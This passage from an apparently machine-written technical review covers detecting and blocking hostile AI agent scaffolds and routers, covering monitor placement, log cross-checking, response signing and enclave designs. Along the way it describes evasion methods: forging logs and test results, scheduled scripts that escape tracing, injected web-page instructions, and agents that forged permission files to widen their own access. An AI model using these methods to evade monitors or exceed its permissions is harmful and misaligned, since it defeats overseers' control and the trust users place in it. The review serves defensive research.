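The 0.8% figure for network isolation therefore doesn't apply to a hostile core that leaves the isolation off. The "off" figures probably underestimate how often attacks would succeed with such a core. With read-only mode off, for instance, only 8.3% of attack checks succeeded, because the model usually didn't do what the planted material suggested. A hostile core can issue the harmful command itself, without relying on the model to do so.

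Designers who rely on the scaffold for enforcement sometimes acknowledge that it can be compromised. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) makes the scaffold a reference monitor, with a trusted set of services that hold the policies and carry out the checks. It accepts that compromising any of these services defeats the whole security boundary. Its remedies include signed components and independent confirmation of what is running, both of which depend on something outside the compromised part.

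Even an attacker short of full control can get past built-in checks, as Fu and colleagues' malicious router did without touching the core.

None of these three studies tests a core written by an attacker, so none measures protection against a hostile core. The protections most likely to work are those that the core can't switch off. For example, a hostile scaffold on an employee's laptop can ignore its own network setting, but a company firewall that blocks all connections to unknown servers will still stop it from reaching them.

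## Where should a monitor sit?

A monitor is useful against a hostile scaffold only if the scaffold can't switch it off or control everything it reads. Moving the monitor out of the scaffold makes it harder to attack but gives it less information about what the agent is doing and why. For most deployments, the best arrangement is probably two independent logs, one at the model provider and one on the machine that runs the agent's commands. The few actions that would be hard to undo also need a check by a person or by the system they affect.

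The table compares five positions. A "resource" is whatever the agent acts on, such as a code repository or a payment system.

| Position | What it can record | What a hostile scaffold could falsify | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the scaffold | The model's input and output, stored memory, approvals and tool calls | All of it, including whether the monitor runs | Programs that act after the agent has exited | Microseconds to milliseconds per step for simple checks |
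| Inference server | Every request it receives and every response it sends | The user's request, the history and the results of earlier actions | What actually ran, and requests sent to other providers | Storage, and less privacy for users |
| Operating system of the execution server | Programs, files and network connections | The apparent reason for an action, or the whole log if the scaffold has administrator rights | Anything that happens on another machine | Running times 0.4–8% longer in tests |
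| Resource | Changes to the resource, and the account that made them | Who decided on the change, because the scaffold uses the user's login | Everything the agent does elsewhere | Separate logs and rules for each resource |
| Approver's separate device | Actions sent for approval | The description of the action, if the scaffold writes it | Actions that don't need approval | A person's time and attention |

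### Visibility and isolation

*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes the same problem for software that monitors a computer for break-ins. If the software runs on the monitored computer, it has an excellent view of what happens there, but an intruder who takes over the computer can blind it or make it report falsehoods. A monitor that reads only network traffic is much harder to attack but has to infer what is happening inside the computer.

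Garfinkel and Rosenblum ran the watched computer as a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A lower layer, now usually called a hypervisor, controls its memory, disk and devices. The monitor sits outside the virtual machine with the hypervisor, so programs inside can't alter it, but it can inspect all their memory and pause the machine if something goes wrong. They also argued that people could check a hypervisor more thoroughly than an operating system, since some hypervisors had only about 30,000 lines of code.

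Their prototype, Livewire, included a "lie detector". It used ordinary commands to get a list of running programs from the virtual machine, then looked for running programs directly in the machine's memory. If a program was in memory but missing from the list, someone had tampered with the machine. The method worked whichever component the intruder had altered. It was especially effective against rootkits, tools that hide an intruder's presence, because all the rootkits they tested could hide running programs.

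The outside view was harder to interpret, though, because the hypervisor provided raw memory and Livewire needed detailed knowledge of the operating system to find the programs and files in it. An attacker could exploit this by switching the machine to a new internal table while the monitor kept checking the old one. Livewire locked only some of these tables against changes.

*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that researchers still often observe a virtual machine from outside because software inside it has trouble detecting the observer. This would help against a scaffold that behaves well only when it detects an observer. Garfinkel and Rosenblum were less confident that a monitor could stay hidden, since small delays can reveal it.

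Some newer hardware rules this method out. *RealmEye* (2026) explains that in "confidential" virtual machines, the hardware stops the hypervisor from reading the machine's memory. A customer who runs an agent in one, or in an enclave, is better protected from the cloud company but can't use this kind of monitor.

*ClawGuard* (2026) takes isolation much further by using a radio receiver to pick up electromagnetic signals from the computer's hardware. It compares these signals with the work the agent is supposed to be doing. The receiver runs no software on the computer, so a hostile program can't edit its readings. But the program could change how it uses the hardware to make different activities harder to tell apart, and the signals carry far less detail than an ordinary log.

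### Inside the scaffold

A monitor inside the scaffold can record events that never reach another machine. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, log eight kinds of event, including when the scaffold shortens the agent's history or saves to memory. They tested the log on 120 normal runs and 120 runs with planted faults, such as a summary that left out one of the user's restrictions. The full log exposed 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms, while a log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7%. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the full log was designed to reveal the kinds of fault they planted.

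These records also add little overhead. Writing one took 12 to 22 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds and 82 microseconds for the other, although checking whether a summary preserves the meaning of a restriction requires an extra model call.

*AgentShield* (2026) sets traps by giving the agent fake tools and credentials that no legitimate task would need. It treats any use of them as a sign that someone has hijacked the agent. Its checks add less than 50 milliseconds to each tool call.

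Neither design is meant to stop a hostile scaffold. *AgentShield* assumes that the attacker can't change the agent's code, and Shah and Kathrotia explicitly exclude a compromised harness. An attacker who controlled the scaffold would know which tools were fake and avoid them, and could also falsify the scaffold's log. Monitors inside the scaffold are still worth having to catch prompt injections and honest mistakes, which are probably more common than hostile scaffolds.

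### The inference server and the execution server

The scaffold cannot alter the provider's log, but the log will contain any false request the scaffold sends. The provider could refuse to return a plainly dangerous response, but that would not stop a command the scaffold wrote itself.

A monitor in the execution server's operating system could record that command, because programs rely on the operating system to open files, start other programs and use the network. But it would have trouble telling whether the command was legitimate, because saving a script for analysing data looks much like saving a malicious one.

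*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "semantic gap" between an agent's intent and its low-level actions. The system tries to close the gap by recording both. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of these programs copy the agent's messages to and from the model before encryption or after decryption, while others record the programs, files and connections the agent uses.

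AgentSight then links each response from the model to the actions it caused. It checks which program started which, whether the action came soon after the response, and whether the same text, such as a file name, appears in both. A second language model reads the result. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to send a list of the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the attack. On three ordinary coding tasks, monitoring increased running time by an average of 2.9%.

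An attacker can break these links by waiting. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run every hour. The system's scheduler, rather than the agent, later started the script, which opened a connection that gave the attacker control. AgentSight would have missed this because it follows only programs descended from the agent. AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on to files the agent writes and programs that later use them. These labels let it trace the connection back to the original request.

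AgentLoupe lengthened running times by 4.5–8.0%. Bao and colleagues tested it on only two attacks and have not measured how often it labels unrelated programs or loses track of related ones.

Both systems read the model's messages by attaching to the encryption library that the scaffold normally uses. A hostile scaffold could evade this by using its own encryption code for the real conversation and sending a harmless decoy through the usual library. If the scaffold runs on its own server, its traffic with the model doesn't pass through the execution server at all. Getting the model's messages from the provider is therefore safer.

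The record of programs, files and connections is more robust, but only if the scaffold lacks administrator rights. *AgentSight* describes the boundaries it watches as tamper-proof, but *ClawGuard* notes that an attacker with full rights over the machine can forge logs, suppress events and prevent monitors inside the kernel from detecting activity. Running the agent's commands in a virtual machine and monitoring from outside it would remove this weakness but give a less detailed view.

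### At the resource

A code repository can record what an agent changed regardless of what the scaffold reports, but its log is less reliable for identifying who was responsible. A hostile scaffold acts with the user's login, so the repository attributes its changes to the user.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes a related failure in an experiment where 12 agents gave themselves wider access by forging the file that defined their permissions. The researchers' first detector looked for references to an unexpected file and found only five of the 12. Most of the other seven went undetected because they had edited the file they already held. The server's log would have shown each of these agents using what looked like valid permissions.

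Checking a resource's state can reveal more than reading a list of actions. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) had agents reconfigure small computer networks. The agents succeeded in 32 of 45 runs, but a checker that read only their commands and the immediate results could not confirm any of the successes. The researchers' system, EvidenceNet, queried the routers after the change and classified all 45 runs correctly.

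The source and age of the evidence mattered as much as its content. In 27 test cases, a reading was out of date, substituted or from the wrong router. EvidenceNet's fixed rules rejected all 27, while a checker that considered only the content accepted them all. Two language models accepted all 24 sets of evidence in which the researchers had planted visible defects. Simple rules caught every one, although the researchers had written them for these particular defects.

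EvidenceNet assumes that the software collecting the readings is honest, so it would not work if a hostile scaffold collected them. Someone also has to specify in advance which readings would show success. This is practical for a network route or a bank transfer but difficult for an open-ended job such as improving a program.

A resource can also block an action. A repository might require a second person's approval before a change reaches the main version of a program, and a hostile scaffold couldn't remove that rule without the right permissions. The repository is less able to prevent theft, because a scaffold that uses the user's login to copy private code may look like the user reading it.

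### On the approver's device

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The people who authorise transfers approved a transaction that their interface had misrepresented. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that malicious JavaScript sent the funds to the attackers' address, and that the FBI has attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government.

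The signatures were genuine, so checking them could not have revealed the fraud. More signers would not have helped either if they had all relied on the same interface. A hostile agent scaffold that controls an approval screen could deceive a user in the same way, though this theft did not involve one.

Moving the approval to a phone or a dedicated device helps if the device receives the actual transaction and produces its own description. If it displays a description written by the scaffold, the user sees the same falsehood on a second screen. The user also has to understand the description. If the device shows a payment as a long string of code, the user still has to rely on the computer to explain it. The payment system must also carry out only the exact transaction the user approved.

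Even with all of this in place, the scaffold could deceive the user about the reason for a payment. If it gave the model a fake invoice, the device would correctly show the amount and the recipient, and the user would have to notice that nobody had ordered anything from that company.

If a device prompted users about every command, they would probably pay little attention to the prompts, as with any others they see often. The device makes more sense for rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as making a large payment or deleting a database.

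### Comparing two logs

Suppose an agent repairs a program. The provider's log lists 200 tool calls that the model issued, and the execution server's log lists 203 that the server ran. An investigator matches identical calls across the two logs and finds three that appear only in the execution server's log. The first opened a file of passwords, the second sent it to an unknown server, and the third deleted the command history. If both logs are complete, the model did not issue these calls, so the scaffold or something else between the provider and the execution server must have added them.

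Comparing the totals would not be enough. A hostile scaffold could skip a security test that the model had requested and run its own command instead, leaving 200 entries in each log. The investigator therefore needs to compare individual calls. Let $P(x)$ be the number of times call $x$ appears in the provider's log, and $E(x)$ the number of times it appears in the execution server's log. The number of added calls is

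$$A = \sum_x \max\bigl(0,\; E(x) - P(x)\bigr),$$

and the number of dropped calls is

$$D = \sum_x \max\bigl(0,\; P(x) - E(x)\bigr).$$

In the first case, $A = 3$ and $D = 0$. When the scaffold swaps one command for another, $A = D = 1$ even though the totals match. The formula also detects when a scaffold repeats a genuine call, for example by making the same payment twice.

Dai and colleagues tested a similar comparison. They kept a log, outside the scaffold's control, of the scaffold's traffic with the model and the programs and files it used. They checked this log and the scaffold's own transcript against each other. In their strictest test, for which they fixed the rules before collecting any transcripts, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered transcripts and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

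They also gave a language model the rules and asked it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. The original rules caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the transcript, because they checked only whether the sentence had occurred at all. The researchers then let each genuine sentence account for only one entry. This caught all 50 attempts in the next round but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered transcripts from one scaffold.

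Real logs won't match as neatly as in the example. An honest scaffold runs some commands of its own, such as hooks, and handles some of the model's calls without involving the execution server. The investigator has to exempt these, and an attacker may be able to hide tampering among them. In another of Dai and colleagues' tests, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered transcripts with only the exemptions they had named beforehand. Adding more exemptions reduced the number flagged to one.

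A log may also have gaps. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, proposes treating an event as "unobserved" only if the relevant log was working at the time, and as "unknown" otherwise. If the provider's log had failed for two minutes that afternoon, the model might have issued the three extra calls. The calls would still deserve investigation but would not prove that the scaffold was hostile.

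### When both logs agree

Comparing the logs does not reveal an attack in which the scaffold deceives the model instead of adding commands. Suppose the scaffold adds an instruction to the user's request to back up the password file to a server the attacker controls. The model issues the harmful calls itself, and the execution server runs them, which gives the attacker the passwords. Both logs contain the same 203 calls, so $A = D = 0$.

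Dai and colleagues tested one form of this deception by changing the output of failing software tests so that both the model and the transcript received the result "passed". Their log of the model's traffic also contained the false result, which misled a language model examining the evidence. But they had also recorded each test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The exit codes exposed the deception in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

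If the scaffold altered the contents of a successfully read file before passing them to the model, the exit code wouldn't reveal it. To make the change detectable, the execution server would need to save what it returned, so that an investigator could compare it with what the model received. Even honest scaffolds sometimes shorten long outputs, so the two would not always match exactly.

A false version of the user's request is harder to detect, because the user normally types the request into the scaffold and keeps no separate copy. A company could have employees assign tasks through a separate system, then compare those tasks with the provider's log. It would still need to distinguish malicious additions from the instructions and project notes that an honest scaffold adds.

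Even then, a company firewall that blocks unknown servers would stop the passwords from leaving.

### Protecting the evidence

A digital signature proves who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. A hostile scaffold with its own signing key could skip all the tests and still sign a statement that they passed.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges this limit. Its system makes a log tamper-evident and can publish fingerprints of the log on a blockchain, so a later intruder can't secretly change earlier entries. If an attacker takes over the machine at time $t_c$, the system can protect entries from before $t_c$ but can't guarantee that later ones are true. This would help a user whose scaffold was compromised by an update last week, but if the scaffold was hostile from installation, there are no earlier entries to protect.

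Brömme's design relies on separating the sources of evidence. The agent can't change the monitor's rules, credentials or stored records, and information flows only from the agent to the monitor. The monitor also tracks each record's source. For example, an agent might report that a payment failed while a gateway recorded sending it and the bank recorded receiving it. The monitor could accept the two outside records and flag the agent's report as conflicting.

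One-way communication doesn't fully protect a monitor that uses a language model. Brömme warns that a compromised agent could put instructions for the monitor in an ordinary file that the monitor will later read. The design therefore doesn't let the monitor's language model change the rules or the evidence. Brömme accepts that the design provides no meaningful assurance if one attacker controls the agent, every source of evidence and the rules. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test a working system.

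In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) built and tested a monitor for a different untrusted component, a service that registers agents and decides which ones may contact each other. They call it the "Provider", but it doesn't run the model. Their monitor matches each request to the service with the resulting change in its database, allowing up to 100 milliseconds for the change to appear. It eventually detected every attack in their detection experiment, while the service kept about 95% of its normal throughput. A more secure alternative, in which several copies of the service and database must agree on each operation, kept only about 1%.

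Laws and colleagues' design gathers evidence without relying on the service's own account. A trusted web server in front of the service can copy its messages. Alternatively, the service must hand over the keys to its encrypted traffic, and the monitor treats any traffic it can't decrypt as a sign of compromise. The monitor can also read the database files from disk, although the prototype used ordinary database queries. Laws and colleagues still assume that the evidence reaches the monitor through tamper-evident channels and that nobody has compromised the monitor.

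They also propose sending the service test requests with known correct answers. Suppose it cheats on a random fraction $\alpha$ of requests, and the user sends $m$ tests every $\delta$ seconds. If each test is sure to reveal cheating when it happens, the expected time to detection is

$$\frac{\delta}{1-(1-\alpha)^m}.$$

With four tests every 15 seconds, a service that cheats on 30% of requests would be caught after about 20 seconds on average, while one that cheats on 0.1% would be caught after about an hour. Users could test a scaffold similarly by giving it simple tasks and looking for unexpected commands. But these estimates assume that the attacker can't recognise the tests. A scaffold that attacked only one company's projects could pass every test run by anyone else.

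Other designs assume a protected log without providing one. ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, proposes a verifier that compares an agent's account of its actions with logs of its activity. The agent is also responsible for producing those logs, and ElBendary leaves tamper-resistant logging to another layer that the paper doesn't develop. Shah and Kathrotia keep their records in a store that the agent can't modify, but the scaffold owns it and writes the entries.

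In their strictest test, Dai and colleagues enforced the separation by confining each run to a network whose only exit was a logging proxy. No attempt to connect by another route succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The outside log, as they stored it, took up 2.78 times as much space as the transcripts it was used to check, mainly because two scaffolds rewrote their entire transcript at every step. Whoever operates such a system could still falsify its log, so an outside investigator would also need the provider's copies.

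## Can signatures and secure hardware replace trust in the scaffold?

Comparing logs usually reveals tampering only after the agent has acted, but cryptography can sometimes stop it earlier. A signature can show that a router has changed a response, and secure hardware can keep the router's owner from reading or changing the traffic. Both protect messages between the model and the scaffold, but they offer much less protection against a hostile scaffold, which can misuse a message that arrives intact. The strongest current designs restrict such a scaffold to actions that a policy permits.

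### Signing the response

A sender signs a message digitally by using a private key to compute a short code from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's owner signed exactly this message. If model providers signed their responses, an agent could reject any response that a router had altered.

Honest routers also change responses, however, for example by reordering fields or adjusting the spacing. When Luo and colleagues tried signing the exact bytes, the check failed on harmless changes like these. Their system, sign-c, therefore signs only what determines the agent's next action: the identifier, name and arguments of each tool call, and the reason the model stopped. It first converts these to a standard form, written $\kappa$. For a request $q$ and tool calls $c$ at turn $t$ of session $s$, it signs

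$$B = \langle s,\; t,\; H(\kappa(q)),\; H(\kappa(c)) \rangle.$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and it is infeasible to find another text with the same fingerprint. Including the session and turn stops a router from reusing an old, genuine response, and including the request's fingerprint ties the response to that request.

A small program on the user's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. A router might remove the signature and pass the response off as an ordinary unsigned one, so the program comes with a rule stating which routes must carry signatures, and it rejects any unsigned response on those routes. The router can still refuse to forward anything, but the user would notice. The rule and the public key must reach the user by a path the router doesn't control, so a reseller that also supplies the checking program could defeat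 the scheme.

In tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and none of 694 unaltered ones. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to model calls that took about 18 seconds. The researchers ran the signing software themselves on a popular open-source relay, so the results don't show whether providers will adopt it. The unaltered responses included some with reordered fields and changed spacing, but none that a router had reassembled from a stream or converted between providers' formats, which seem more likely to be falsely rejected.

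The protection depends on what the signature covers and whose signatures the client trusts, as Wu and colleagues point out in their study of relays. In sign-c, the model's written explanation is unsigned, so a router could leave the command alone and change the explanation, which might persuade a developer to approve an unwise command.

### Several intermediaries

Some intermediaries change messages for legitimate reasons. A company gateway might add a policy notice or remove confidential details from a reply, and a simple signature check would flag both as tampering.

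*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that each trusted intermediary sign a receipt for the changes it makes. Each receipt contains fingerprints of the version the intermediary received and the version it passed on. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from the request the user sent to the one the provider answered, and a similar chain can cover the response. If an untrusted reseller changes the request, the chain breaks.

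The user can also choose which parts of the request the signature must cover, and can name fields that must stay absent. For example, a user who sends no list of tools can require that field to stay absent, so a router can't secretly add one.

Providers often send a response in pieces, so AEX links the pieces together. Let $h_i$ be a fingerprint of piece $i$ and its position. The chain starts with a value $C_0$ computed from the request, and each piece updates it:

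$$C_i = H(C_{i-1} \parallel h_i),$$

where $\parallel$ means joining the two values. After the last piece, the provider signs the final value. Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes that value, and a missing final signature shows that someone cut the response short.

The final signature may arrive too late, though, because an agent can start running a tool call before the response ends. AEX lets the provider sign checkpoints during the response, but only if no intermediary rewrites the stream. Otherwise, a careful client has to wait for the final signature before running the tool call.

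A receipt identifies who made a change but doesn't show whether the change was good, so the chain is still valid if a trusted gateway inserts a harmful command and signs for it. Guan also says AEX can't prove which model answered or rule out a hidden prompt. So far Guan has tested a prototype with simulated providers and gateways.

### Do major providers sign tool calls?

The major providers do not appear to sign tool calls in a way that users can check. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and classed Anthropic and Google as signing tool calls or the reasoning behind them. These signatures let the provider recognise its own material when the scaffold sends it back, but Ansari notes that they don't let third parties verify where a response came from. An agent can't use them to find out whether a router changed a command.

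Anthropic protects its model's reasoning with a signature. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* describes a "signature" field that carries the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the server decrypts when the scaffold returns it in a later request. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which documents Amazon's version of the service, states that the field is used to verify that Claude generated the reasoning.

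Google comes closer to signing tool calls. According to its *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 attaches an encrypted record of its reasoning to a tool call, and the server rejects the next request if the record is missing. But when the model makes several calls at once, only the first carries a record. Google also documents placeholder values that skip the check, so developers can include calls from other models in the history. Google says the record is meant to preserve the model's reasoning between steps, and users have no key to check it.

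OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning for use in later turns, according to its *websocket events*. Ansari found no signatures on tool calls at OpenAI or Amazon. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a signature that anyone could verify, and nobody who replied named an existing one. This is weak evidence, but it fits Ansari's findings.

The existing signatures limit a hostile scaffold slightly. The scaffold can't easily invent private reasoning and attribute it to the model, because it can't produce the encrypted record. It can still rewrite the user's request, the tool results and the visible conversation, which is enough for most of the deceptions described earlier.

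Overhead is probably not the main obstacle to better signatures. Luo and colleagues estimate that a provider would need one key pair and one signature per response. EigenLabs, a small provider, already offers something similar. Its *Verify Signature* describes a signature that users can check, covering the model's name, the prompt and the output. However, the documented format joins these parts without separators, so someone could move the last words of the prompt to the start of the output and the signature would still match.

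### Public logs

A signature doesn't show whether everyone received the same release. A dishonest vendor could sign a normal release for most customers and a malicious one for a single company. A public append-only log makes this much harder to hide.

The vendor records a fingerprint of each release in the log, and the installer rejects any release whose fingerprint isn't there. The log provides one proof that it contains the fingerprint and another that it still contains everything the installer saw before. An attacker who wants to send one company a special version must therefore publish that version's fingerprint in the log, or the installer will reject it.

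How much a release log helps depends on what the attacker has compromised. In the Cursor incident, the attacker got into the cache that supplied extensions. An editor that accepted only releases in a log controlled by Anthropic would probably have rejected the malicious copy. In the LiteLLM compromise, if the attackers had a stolen publishing token, they might have been able to log their release too. The log would have preserved evidence of the release, but someone would still have had to find the malicious code.

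The log's operator might also show different logs to different users. One user can't detect this alone, so outside observers have to compare the versions they receive.

### How AEGIS seals a router

An enclave is a part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. A remote user also needs to know which program is running inside it, so the hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded program, called a measurement, and signs a statement containing it. The user can check this signed statement, called an attestation, to tell whether the owner loaded a different program.

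AEGIS, the system in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, uses an enclave to protect users from a malicious router operator. It works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code and enters the release in a public log. The client reviews the code, rebuilds the program and saves its measurement.
2. At the start of a session, a small program on the client's machine sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing that number, its measurement and a fingerprint of its encryption certificate.
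3. The client's program compares these with what it expects. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
4. The enclave decrypts the request and asks the operator's ordinary server which provider account to use. The server can name a destination but can't supply an address. The enclave looks up the address in a list that is part of its measured code.
5. The enclave forwards the request to the provider and relays the response, leaving the contents of both unchanged.
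6. The enclave reports the token counts, completion status and response time to the operator, who needs them for billing.

The operator can therefore run the business without reading the conversations. If the list of addresses contains only honest providers, it also prevents a fraud like GTG-50021's, in which a reseller secretly sent requests for Claude to a different model.

The third step matters because some existing gateways let the client verify a response only after sending its request. By then a dishonest operator may already have copied any passwords in the request. AEGIS also avoids AEX's problem with early tool calls. Every piece of the response travels over a connection to a program the client has already checked, so the agent can safely act on each piece as it arrives.

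The researchers call the central property faithful relay. Let $b$ be the body of the request the client submits and $b'$ the body a provider receives. Let $r$ be the response the provider returns and $r'$ the response the client accepts. The relay is faithful if, for any strategy a malicious operator might use,

$$\Pr[\, b' \neq b \;\lor\; r' \neq r \,] \leq \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

The left side is the probability that the operator gets an altered request or response accepted. On the right, $\lambda$ measures the strength of the cryptography, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ becomes vanishingly small as $\lambda$ grows. The bound doesn't rule out blocking a request, because the client then has no altered response to accept.

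The proof assumes that the hardware works, that the encrypted connections are secure and that the program in the enclave passes messages on unchanged. To support the last assumption, the researchers tested the program and kept it short enough to review, but they haven't proved that it leaves messages unchanged.

### What the AEGIS tests found

The researchers tried four attacks: changing a tool call, swapping a software package for a malicious one, making such changes only after a trigger, and copying secrets. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. An operator who can't alter the text can't alter it after a trigger either, so AEGIS should also stop routers that wait to attack and would pass a short test.

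AEGIS's trusted program has 851 lines of code. By a broader count that the researchers used for both systems, it has 1,236 lines and the nearest open-source alternative has 10,434. The alternative also converts messages and handles payments inside its enclave. AEGIS leaves such work outside, which keeps the review of its trusted code manageable and allows the billing software to change without another review.

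To test whether users could delegate the review to coding agents, the researchers planted ten violations of the security rules in a small test program and asked Claude Code and Codex to find them. Claude Code found all ten, Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about how well the agents would find flaws that an attacker has carefully disguised. One of the two violations Codex missed involved a mismatched destination, a kind of flaw that might send private text to the wrong place.

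For small requests, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay without an enclave, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds. The added delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 for a 4-megabyte one, such as a request containing images. The delay tests used a local stand-in for the provider, but in separate tests all 300 requests to three real services succeeded.

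These drawbacks are small enough that adoption is the bigger problem. AEGIS works without the provider's help, but the router's operator has to install it. Companies could insist on it when they choose a router. Operators of the cheap, informal routers in the 428-router test have less reason to offer it, and the dishonest ones among them have good reason to avoid it.

### Putting the agent in protected hardware

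AEGIS's protection ends at the client's machine, where the scaffold reads the response. Two other systems extend secure hardware to the agent itself.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system for running AI agents whose main adversary is the cloud company that owns the computers. Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, whose memory the cloud company can't read. Omega doesn't give each agent its own machine because each machine takes about 18 seconds to start and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 at once.

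Inside the machine, the processor enforces several levels of privilege. The agents run at the lowest level. An orchestrator one level up starts them, checks their tool calls and messages against the user's policy, and keeps a tamper-evident log. The agents can't reach the orchestrator's memory. The language model also runs on protected hardware. This removes the need for a router or an outside provider, but only if Omega's operator can obtain the model's weights.

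Omega's attestation can cover prompts and models as well as program code. Such attestation might have exposed the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, if someone outside xAI knew what measurement to expect. But Omega trusts its orchestrator, which does part of a scaffold's job, so the policy checks would be worthless if an attacker wrote the orchestrator.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) makes fewer assumptions about the software that runs the agent. It puts the agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The agent's machine can hold an unmodified product such as Claude Code or Codex, including its tools and its connection to the model. The paper assumes that an attacker may control everything on that machine, including the operating system and the agent's launcher, and that the owner of the physical computer may be hostile.

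The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own. To open a file or contact a server, it must send a request to the supervisor's machine, which checks the request against a policy and logs it. The supervisor also keeps the user's credentials and uses them only for approved requests. If the scaffold found another route to the network, it still wouldn't have those credentials.

Abdollahi and colleagues argue that a supervisor is exposed when it shares a virtual machine with the agent. Omega's privilege levels reduce this danger, but Airlock's separation is stronger because an agent that takes over its own operating system must still break into another machine to reach the supervisor. Airlock can also copy its audit records to an external append-only ledger, in case an attacker later takes over the supervisor.

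The main drawback is that data moved between the two machines 51–70% more slowly than between programs on one machine, although the researchers expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. They measured the slowdown on a development board that approximates the Arm hardware Airlock needs, and they have not yet adapted the design to AMD or Intel processors.

The table compares the five designs.

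| Design | Who has to adopt it | Main adversary | What a hostile scaffold could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign-c | Model provider and user | Router | Skip the check or run a different command |
| AEX | Provider, trusted intermediaries and user | Untrusted intermediaries | Ignore the result of the check |
| AEGIS | Router operator and user | Router operator | Read and misuse everything the client receives |
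| Omega | Whoever hosts the agents and the model | Cloud company | Anything the policy allows; more if the orchestrator is hostile |
| Airlock | Whoever runs the agent's computer | The agent's software and the computer's owner | Deceive the model, and do anything the policy allows |

Airlock is the only one of the five designed to withstand an attacker who controls all the software around the model on the agent's machine. But its protection depends on the policy. If the policy lets the agent update a code repository, a hostile scaffold can add a security flaw to the update. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude this kind of misuse from their guarantees.

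### Limits of attestation

A malicious program can pass attestation. If a vendor published a scaffold with a hidden backdoor, a user could rebuild it, match the measurement, verify the attestation and still run the backdoor. Someone has to read the code to find the backdoor, which is realistic for AEGIS's 851 lines but much harder for a full coding scaffold. Abdollahi and colleagues add that attestation doesn't show whether an attacker has taken over a program since the hardware measured it.

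The hardware can also fail. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* cites attacks from 2015 and 2018 that extracted secrets from Intel's enclaves. One of them, Foreshadow, obtained the keys that Intel's hardware used for attestation, and anyone with such a key could forge a statement that an honest program was running. These attacks are old and AEGIS uses a different platform, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so they don't show that AEGIS is vulnerable. But AEGIS, Omega and Airlock all exclude physical attacks, and none guarantees protection against every leak through the hardware's behaviour.

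Some information escapes even if the enclave works perfectly. The operator of an AEGIS router can see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of a response. Earlier research showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct text from such patterns, and the operator has an advantage over an eavesdropper because it can collect matching examples through its own provider accounts. Padding every piece to the same size would hide the sizes, but the prototype doesn't do this.

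AEGIS and sign-c also depend on an honest provider. If the provider returned a harmful command, AEGIS would deliver it unchanged and sign-c would verify it as genuine. AEGIS identifies the provider by its web certificate, so an attacker with a false certificate from a compromised authority might be able to impersonate the provider.

### After delivery

A hostile scaffold can discard a signed tool call and run a different command, even after the user's machine has verified the call. Luo and colleagues exclude malicious agent software from their threat model, and their check protects the message only until the agent receives it.

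Moving the signature check to the execution server would help. If the server ran only commands with a valid signature from the provider, the scaffold couldn't substitute its own. The server would also have to refuse repeated calls and exempt an honest scaffold's own commands, such as hooks. Luo and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would need a kind of signature the major providers don't yet offer.

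The scaffold could still give the model a false task and obtain a genuine signature on a harmful command. The signature would at least help an investigator, because sign-c's version includes a fingerprint of the request. If the scaffold later produced an innocent request and claimed that the model had answered that one, the fingerprints wouldn't match.

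## Can the model tell that its scaffold is hostile?

Signatures and secure hardware don't stop a scaffold from giving the model a false task, and the model generally can't recognise one. Models catch some careless forgeries, and recent models can sometimes tell when someone else wrote text attributed to them. But they rarely mention this unless asked, and some also deny producing work that they did produce.

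### Why a consistent forgery works

The scaffold writes nearly everything the model reads. Suppose a security tester asks an agent to scan a client's network, and the client has agreed. A spy's scaffold can send exactly the same text about a network whose owner knows nothing about it. Call this text $c$. Apart from chance, the model's response depends only on $c$, so

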